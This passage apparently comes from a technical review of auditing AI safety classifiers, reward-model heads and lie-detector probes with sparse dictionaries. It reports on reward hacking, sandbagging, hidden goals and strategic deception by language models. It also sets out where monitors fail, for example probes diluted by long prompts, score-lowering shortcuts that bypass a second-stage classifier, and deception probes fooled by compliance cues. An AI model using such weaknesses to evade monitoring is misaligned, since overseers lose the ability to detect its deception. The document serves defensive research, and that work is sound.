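An auditor could test the shrinkage explanation by keeping the same active directions for each prompt, refitting their amounts to minimise the reconstruction error, and training another classifier on the new residual. If this classifier performed much worse than the one trained on the original residual, shrinkage would explain most of the result. If it still performed well, the dictionary would probably be missing relevant concepts.

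In one test on Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary classifier did worse than the raw-activation classifier. Adding the residual classifier's prediction as an extra input closed the gap, so the named directions alone were missing useful information.

### Harmful intent in Gemma 2

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied a broader task, detecting whether a user intends harm. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with changes in wording absent from the training data. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they expected probes using only a few dictionary directions to work better on unfamiliar inputs.

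Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new prompts. Probes using five or more dictionary directions were nearly perfect on prompts like the training ones but did worse on the new ones. Probes trained on the dictionary's reconstructions also did slightly worse than probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some relevant information.

This differs from one of Anthropic's results. When Bricken and colleagues translated their test prompts into other languages and encodings, the dictionary classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The two studies differed in topic, model, dictionary and pooling, so neither shows which kind of classifier is generally more robust.

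Marks, who led the nurse-and-professor experiment, objected that the Google DeepMind test is weak evidence about the quality of dictionaries, because even a perfect dictionary might not help a classifier that is only required to use fewer directions. He thinks a fairer test would let a person read the directions and exclude the inappropriate ones.

If no single direction captures harmful intent well, the concept will be spread over many entries in the ranking. The auditor then cannot approve one direction called "harmful intent" and treat the rest as shortcuts, because directions for violence, secrecy or technical detail may all be partly legitimate.

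Smith and colleagues did find their dictionary useful for checking data. One of the best directions for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless dataset included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the ordinary probes also benefited from the dictionary. They think they might have missed the problem with linear probes alone, but acknowledge that the simpler ranking method of Kantamneni and colleagues would probably have found it too.

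The problem was in the data, so a dictionary for any suitable language model could have revealed it. A developer could therefore check training prompts with an open model before training a classifier on a larger one.

### Classifiers in use

Deployed screening systems are more complicated than a single weight vector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads activations from all the model's layers as the model generates each token, and the system smooths the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the exchange. The final logit is then 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the fine-tuned classifier's.

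The probe is still linear, so an auditor can split its score exactly. With L layers and an average over M tokens, the part due to the dictionary directions is

(1/M) Σ_t Σ_ℓ Σ_i z_{t,ℓ,i}(w_{ℓ,i}·θ_ℓ),

where t runs over the tokens, ℓ over the layers and i over the directions in each layer's dictionary. The constants and residuals make up the rest. This requires a dictionary for every layer, and the auditor has to add up versions of the same concept that appear in different layers. Auditing just one layer would miss part of the score, and Cunningham and colleagues found that probes using fewer layers performed worse.

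In a month-long trial on real traffic without enforcement, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The second classifier therefore cleared about 99% of what it received. A shortcut that raises the probe's score does limited harm because the second classifier can correct the mistake. A shortcut that lowers the score is more dangerous, since the second classifier never receives exchanges below the threshold. An audit of the probe alone is most useful for finding shortcuts that lower the score.

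Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests are harder to decompose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that a linear probe averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the harmful requests placed in very long prompts. Averaging dilutes high scores, so if one token in a thousand scores 50 and the others score −1, the average is about −0.95. The probe selected for further experiments missed 3% of these requests. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

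When the classifier takes the highest score across windows, the auditor can still decompose the score of the window that produced it. The neural network is harder to audit because a direction no longer has a fixed effect on the score. Suppose the score is max(0, a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the prompt concerns chemistry and b is 1 if it asks for instructions. Each concept alone gives a score of 0, and both together give 1. Removing either one from a prompt that contains both lowers the score by 1, so their separate effects add up to twice the actual score. The auditor therefore has to test combinations of concepts as well as single ones.

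The form of the classifier therefore determines how much of the method still works:

| Form of classifier | Whether the score splits exactly |
|---|---|
| Linear probe averaged over tokens | Yes, after averaging the contributions |
| Highest linear score among tokens or windows | Yes, for the token or window with the highest score |
| Linear probe on the highest value of each entry | Not into the directions of any one token |
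| Linear probe on several layers | Yes, with a dictionary for each layer |
| Neural network applied to each token | No, because a direction's effect varies |
| Fine-tuned language model with a linear head | Only at the layer that feeds the head |

The Gemini researchers also trained 100 versions of each type of probe from different random starting points and kept the one with the best validation score. An auditor should examine that version.

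### Rare topics and the work of reading

General text contains little about bioweapons, so a dictionary trained on it may have few directions for the distinctions that matter in screening. Bricken and colleagues therefore trained their dictionaries on extra biology text, which improved the dictionary classifier on every test set except the human-written one. Smith and colleagues continued training their dictionary on real chat responses. Its best single direction then detected harmful intent much better, but still not as well as an ordinary probe.

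Fine-tuning a classifier creates another gap because it changes the activations that the dictionary has to describe. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied dictionaries for the language model Llama 3.1 8B to response-scoring models that other developers had fine-tuned from it. The dictionaries worked well for the first ten layers, but their reconstruction error rose by orders of magnitude in later layers. The head reads the last layer, so auditing it would probably require a new dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model.

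Interpreting the directions also takes work, and automatic labels can hide the shortcut. In Sun and colleagues' study, one direction responded to the markers for bold text, but a language model described it as responding to "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". An auditor who read only that label might think the direction was about content, although the examples make the formatting obvious.

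Filtering directions by relevance can hide shortcuts from an auditor. *SAFER* (2025) uses a dictionary to study how a model scores safe and unsafe responses, and keeps only the directions rated most relevant to safety. That is sensible for studying safety concepts, but it would remove the academic-formatting direction before an auditor saw it. To find shortcuts, the auditor should first rank directions by their effect on the score, then look for irrelevant ones near the top.

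### Reward-model heads

Reward models are a more natural target for the method. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores regardless of quality, the language model may learn to write long answers, which is an example of reward hacking. Many reward models end in a linear head that produces a single number, so the method can split the score into dictionary directions as it does a probe's logit.

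*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software for this calculation but had not yet run it with a dictionary. The paper instead compares the heads of two reward models with six directions learned from contrasting examples. In the model Skywork, "agreement" had the highest cosine similarity with the head, at 0.34. "Confidence" and "hedging" had similarities of 0.26 and 0.25, although one would expect these near-opposites to have opposite signs. The directions may share something unrelated to their names, such as a general difference between the two sets of examples.

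Nadaf also added each direction to Skywork's activations and found that the reward rose linearly. For all six concepts, the slope was about 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosine similarity. A linear head guarantees this pattern if the direction is added just before it, so the linear rise is weak evidence that the model represents these concepts as directions.

In another test, Nadaf measured how much each of 64 network components contributed directly to the reward, and how much replacing its output changed the reward. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for the other model, ArmoRM, based on one pair of responses for each of three categories. Late components write directly to the layer that the head reads, while early ones act through the components that follow. This does not undermine alignment scores at the last layer, where removing a direction changes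 the reward by exactly that direction's contribution, but it means the scores cannot show where in the network a shortcut arises.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, carried out a fuller dictionary audit. They assumed that the auditor could sample responses from a language model before and after reward training, but could not see the reward model. They trained a substitute reward model to explain the change in behaviour, then learned a dictionary for its last activations by minimising

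‖x − x̂‖² + λ(θ·x − θ·x̂)².

The second term equals λ(θ·r)², so training specifically reduces the part of the score that the dictionary does not explain. This addresses a weakness of ordinary dictionaries, but each head needs its own dictionary.

The method flags a direction as suspicious if its average contribution on known examples of reward hacking is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual average. It flagged 22 directions related to excessive length and 19 related to excessive refusal. The combined contribution of these directions identified hacked responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91. However, the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of a problem, so it is poorly suited to finding a shortcut that nobody has anticipated.

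Sun and colleagues tested removing formatting directions from six reward models. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with formatting marks and one without, used them to find ten formatting directions in the early layers, and set those directions to zero. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on average when the worse response had the better formatting, fell by 5.1 points when the better response did, and fell by 1.0 point when the formatting was the same. This is the pattern one would expect from removing a shortcut, and because the pairs differed only in formatting, it is much clearer that the shortcut was formatting.

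*HARVE* (2026) edits the head instead. The method takes pairs of responses in which the reward model scores one that exploits a known weakness higher than a better one, and averages the differences between their activations. This average, scaled to length 1, is a direction v. Replacing θ with θ − (θ·v)v removes v's effect on the head's output. But the responses in each pair also differ in quality, so v may contain information that the reward model should keep. Pairs with identical wording, like those of Sun and colleagues, reduce this risk.

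Finding the more obvious shortcuts may not require a dictionary. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a reward model with about seven billion parameters penalised web addresses, but removing the relevant directions explained only part of the penalty. A reader then searched the training data for the start of a web address and found it only in the rejected response in 940 pairs and only in the preferred response in 199. This simple count revealed the likely source of the shortcut, although someone first had to think of counting web addresses.

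A developer can also make the head readable from the start. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) places the head directly on the dictionary values of an intermediate layer and discards the layers above it. The auditor can then read the weights of the model in use, without needing a substitute. The same design would work for a screening classifier, but Google DeepMind's results suggest it might handle unfamiliar requests less well than an ordinary probe.

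## Truth and deception probes

Some probes monitor a language model for statements it represents as false, or for attempts to mislead a user. These probes are harder to audit than a hair-colour classifier because researchers seldom know for certain which statements are lies. The lies they collect also tend to differ from honest answers in other ways, such as in the instructions the model received.

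### What the probe reads and what moves the model

Tiwari and colleagues audited a truth probe. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements about subjects such as cities and inventors, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded its activations just before it answered "True" or "False". Their probe is a single direction in these activations that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

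They ranked the 16,384 directions of a published dictionary in two ways. One ranking used the size of the alignment score with the probe. The other used the sensitivity of the model's own answer:

sensitivity to direction i = average of |∂M/∂z_i|, where M = logit of "True" − logit of "False".

This measures how much the model's preference for "True" changes when z_i changes slightly. The two rankings overlapped little, sharing 2 of their top 16 directions and 22 of their top 200. That is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 200 would share about 2.4.

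The researchers then removed 16 directions at a time and measured the effect on the model's answers and on the probe's score:

| Directions removed | Answers that changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Largest alignment scores | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 5.5% |
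| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The set in the top row comes from the learned filter described earlier. Removing these 16 dictionary directions had almost the same effect as removing the probe's entire direction, which changed 18.1% of the answers.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights alone do not identify the directions the model uses. That conclusion about the model is sound, but an audit of a probe is meant to find what changes the probe's score. A lie detector that responds to punctuation will raise false alarms whether or not punctuation affects the model's answers. The small overlap between the rankings is therefore not evidence against the audit.

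The best-aligned directions moved the probe's own score much less than the filter's directions did, which is a bigger problem for the audit. The filter had an advantage because the researchers trained it on these same statements, but an auditor with access to the probe could do the same.

Removing directions did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 directions that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Part of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 statements, but the removal also changed a larger share of its "True" answers (12%) than of its "False" ones (4%). Because it answered "True" 89% of the time, the model was also not very consistent in following the instruction to lie, so the experiment is better evidence about True/False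 answers than about deception.

The researchers also tried the method on a code-cheating probe, which detects programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. The residual accounted for 74% of the probe's score. Removing 50 dictionary directions changed 33% of the probe's decisions on rebuilt activations but only 2% on the original ones.

Tiwari and colleagues left a logistic regression probe out of their main analysis because its most important directions changed with the penalty on large weights. But a deployed probe has only one set of weights, so an auditor can still describe it, though they would need to repeat the audit whenever the developer retrains it.

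### Labels that always agree

Truth may coincide with something else throughout a probe's training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report that value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either one.

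In conversations with rivals, the true value and the prescribed answer are opposite labels, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the true value has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived rivals every time. A probe trained on ally conversations then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

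A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, and the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement. The prompt also states the secret value, so this probe may have detected a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything like a belief.

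Perfect accuracy on honest conversations did not show which rule a probe had learned. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared a probe retrained for one version of the prompt with one carried over unchanged from another version. Both classified every ally conversation in the test set correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986. Because the probes have different weights, a dictionary with separate directions for the truth and the prescribed answer could in principle reveal the difference without any rival conversations.

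Combining datasets can create the same ambiguity. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes to tell whether Qwen3-14B was working on a deductive, inductive or abductive problem. The best probe was 100% accurate, but each type of problem came from a different benchmark, and the benchmarks differed in format. One offered two possible answers and the others offered four.

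Sahoo and colleagues removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance for three types of reasoning. This does not establish their conclusion that the probe detected only format. Each type of reasoning had its own benchmark, so removing what the benchmark predicts also removes any linear trace of a real difference in reasoning. They acknowledge that this step may discard a genuine signal.

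The experiment shows that these data cannot separate format from reasoning. A deception probe has the same weakness if its examples of lies come from one dataset and its examples of honest answers from another.

### Which of two cues a probe learns

When two attributes always occur together in training, a test on new combinations can show which one the classifier learned. Researchers did this for 37 attributes of text, mostly with the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. For each pair of attributes, they had another model write passages with all four combinations. They trained on two of the combinations and tested on the others, as in this example:

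| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Training, class X | Test |
| English | Test | Training, class Y |

A classifier can separate the training passages by language or by whether they contain code. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on this pair, it assigned Spanish prose to class X and English code to class Y, so it had learned to classify by language.

Across 663 pairs, a single number for each attribute, its strength, predicted most of the results. For pairs left out of the calculation, the strengths correctly predicted 96.5% of the time which attribute a probe would follow. Language and the replacement of letters with digits were among the strongest attributes. Lying and sycophancy, which here meant going along with a user's false claim, were among the weakest. A probe trained on lies that all share a conspicuous style will therefore probably learn the style.

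A short calculation explains why. Suppose language shifts the activation by u or −u from the average, and lying shifts it by v or −v. If the two always go together in training, the class averages differ along u + v, so a simple probe has θ = u + v. When they conflict, a passage has the activation u − v, and its score is

(u + v)·(u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

The probe follows whichever attribute moves the activation further. If u has length 3 and v has length 1, the score is 8 in favour of language.

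A dictionary audit could reveal this shortcut. If u and v are perpendicular, directions of length 1 for language and lying have alignment scores of 3 and 1 and contributions of 9 and 1. But the dictionary needs a separate direction for each concept, so its training text should include honest and false passages in both languages.

Several obvious remedies had little effect on probes. Making the losing attribute more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, reversed only one of the 663 results. Naming the intended attribute in the prompt did not help much either. Adding a third combination to the training data worked better, and classifiers handled the fourth correctly in 69% of cases. Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying.

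AI agents carried out most of the experiments, and the researchers say they did not review the code in detail. They think at least one conclusion is probably wrong but are about 80% confident in the overall story. The ranking for probes was nearly identical in four other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

The study is also only indirect evidence about lie detectors, because the model was reading false passages that another model had written. Its activations might differ more strongly when it lies itself.

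Another way to estimate a classifier's reliance on a cue is to compare two probes. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) planted cues in training data and fine-tuned small models on it to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Singh then calculated the cosine similarity between the weights of a sentiment probe and those of a cue probe.

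One cue put negative texts in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training examples had this cue, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy on unaltered text was only 49%, and the weights of the sentiment probe and the cue probe were relatively well aligned. A speaker label at the start of the text was also easy to detect in the activations, but its probe was closer to perpendicular to the sentiment probe, and the model's accuracy fell less. The similarity between the probes was therefore more informative than whether a probe could detect the cue. However, low similarity did not rule out a shortcut, since Llama was about 30 percentage points more accurate on text with the speaker label than on text without it.

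### Setting truth against possible confounds

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested existing lie detectors on examples where truth conflicts with something it usually accompanies. They examined three possible confounds:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually find true answers more probable than false ones. The test prompt contains wrong answers to earlier questions and a rule that rewards them, so the model expects another wrong answer.
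- **A persona's belief.** The prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, without telling it to express that belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a sum in square brackets. The correct answer uses the wrong brackets, and the incorrect answer uses the right ones.

They also built a larger test with 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each true answer and each false answer follows the same persona prompt, so the prompt gives no clue to which is which. These are the AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

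| Training data | 15 personas | Likelihood | Persona's belief | Compliance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

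The last row shows the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions where the prompt requires a wrong answer, so truth and compliance conflict. Every earlier probe they tested failed at least one of the three confound tests. On the compliance test, most of them ranked the answers in nearly reverse order, which suggests they had learned to score compliant answers as honest.

The new probe's perfect scores are unsurprising because the researchers designed its training data to separate truth from these confounds. Its result on the 15 personas is better evidence, since its training data included no anti-factual personas.

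A probe could pass all three confound tests and still fail elsewhere. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on those tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 on the personas. Von Klinski and colleagues think other confounds remain to be identified. A dictionary could suggest which ones to test for, much as it drew attention to academic formatting in the bioweapons classifier.

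An AUROC far below 0.5 is a useful warning that the pattern a probe learned is reversed in the test data. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found such a case with Mistral Small 3.1 in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained probes on several kinds of lies and tested them on answers in which the model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. Five kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, so they generally rated the lies as more honest than the truthful answers.

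Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way from ordinary lies. Compliance could be a simpler explanation. Safety training teaches models to withhold hazardous knowledge, so a false denial may look more compliant than an honest admission. Much of the training data also came from DolusChat, the dataset used for the probe that scored 0.032 on the compliance test. Testing the same probes on both sets of examples would help distinguish between the two explanations.

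The same study found that a dictionary for Gemma 2 27B retained most of the information needed to detect lies. A probe trained and tested on the same type of lie did about as well with the dictionary's z values as with raw activations. For the denials of hazardous knowledge, the AUROC was 0.76 with z values and 0.79 with raw activations. A dictionary audit is therefore more promising here than it was for the code-cheating probe, although an existing probe could still rely on the residual.

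### Choosing directions by their descriptions

If some of a probe's directions are specific to its training data, removing them should help it detect other kinds of deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, using principal components instead of a learned dictionary. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them.

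They trained a probe on role-played deception by Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on other kinds of deception, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and false reports about insider trading. They tried several ways of choosing among the first 100 components.

Keeping the components that mattered most to the original probe brought no improvement. But a search that used labelled examples from the new tests found small sets of about 8 to 15 components that worked well.

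The researchers then tried to find such components without labels from the new tests. For each component, a language model read the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and described the difference. It also rated how well that difference was likely to carry over to other situations. The researchers kept the 19 components that received the highest rating in two separate runs and trained a new probe on them.

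| Test | Original probe | Chosen by description | Chosen with test labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On a third test, the original probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

This supports deciding which concepts a classifier should use, a step of the audit that otherwise depends on human judgement. The descriptions helped identify which directions were specific to the training data, while the size of the weights did not. But the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset, and an AUROC of 0.662 is too low for a useful monitor of sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars also did not remove individual components to check that they match their descriptions.

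### Testing a probe with few real lies

Researchers have few examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to achieve something by creating a false belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why the examples usually used instead are ambiguous. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its own posture and gaze in its answer, as if writing fiction.

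Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may not have been a lie. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, which makes its answer much easier to label as a lie. But if all the labelled lies come from such cases, a probe that detects only openly stated intentions will pass the test.

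Lie detectors that work well on instructed lies may not work as well on spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for lie detectors on two Llama models, but only 0.53 to 0.72 on lies the models told without being instructed to.

*Position* (2026) lists several cues that deception probes may respond to, including high-stakes vocabulary, role-play and negative sentiment. A complete test for such a confound needs honest and deceptive examples, each with and without the cue. Honest examples with these cues are easy to produce, so an auditor can test for false alarms without any deceptive examples. If the probe is linear, the auditor can also measure how much a cue adds to the score by comparing honest texts that differ only in that cue, as in the earlier matched comparison of women and men.

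The same number can help predict which lies the probe will miss. Suppose a probe flags scores above 2 and role-play adds 1.5. A lie told during role-play might score 2.5, but the same lie in an ordinary conversation would score 1 and escape detection. This assumes the cue shifts activations the same way for lies as for honest answers, which the auditor can check using lies the model was instructed to tell.

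Testing a probe on identical text from an honest model and a lying one rules out many confounds. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Telling FIBS* with two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though one of them has it. Their probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. They had trained it on other conversations, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples and controls for length and number of messages. Where models had generated their own lies, the researchers also added text the models had not written, so that authorship would not predict the label.

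An unrelated difference between the two models could still affect such a comparison. Adding a denial that is true for the first model and false for the second would guard against this, because a constant difference between the models cannot produce the right answer both times. Confound tests like this one are especially important for probes that are small neural networks, as the probe here is, because their scores do not split exactly into contributions from dictionary directions.

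Real lies are most valuable for the final test, so researchers should keep them out of the training data. They should also use the same probe throughout, because retraining it for each condition can create differences like those Jayabahu found. Even then, a small sample can reveal only a strong confound. If a probe detects 80% of lies and the auditor has ten lies with the cue and ten without, the standard error of the difference in detection rates is about 18 percentage points. The cue would have to change the detection rate by roughly 35 points for the test to distinguish its effect from chance.
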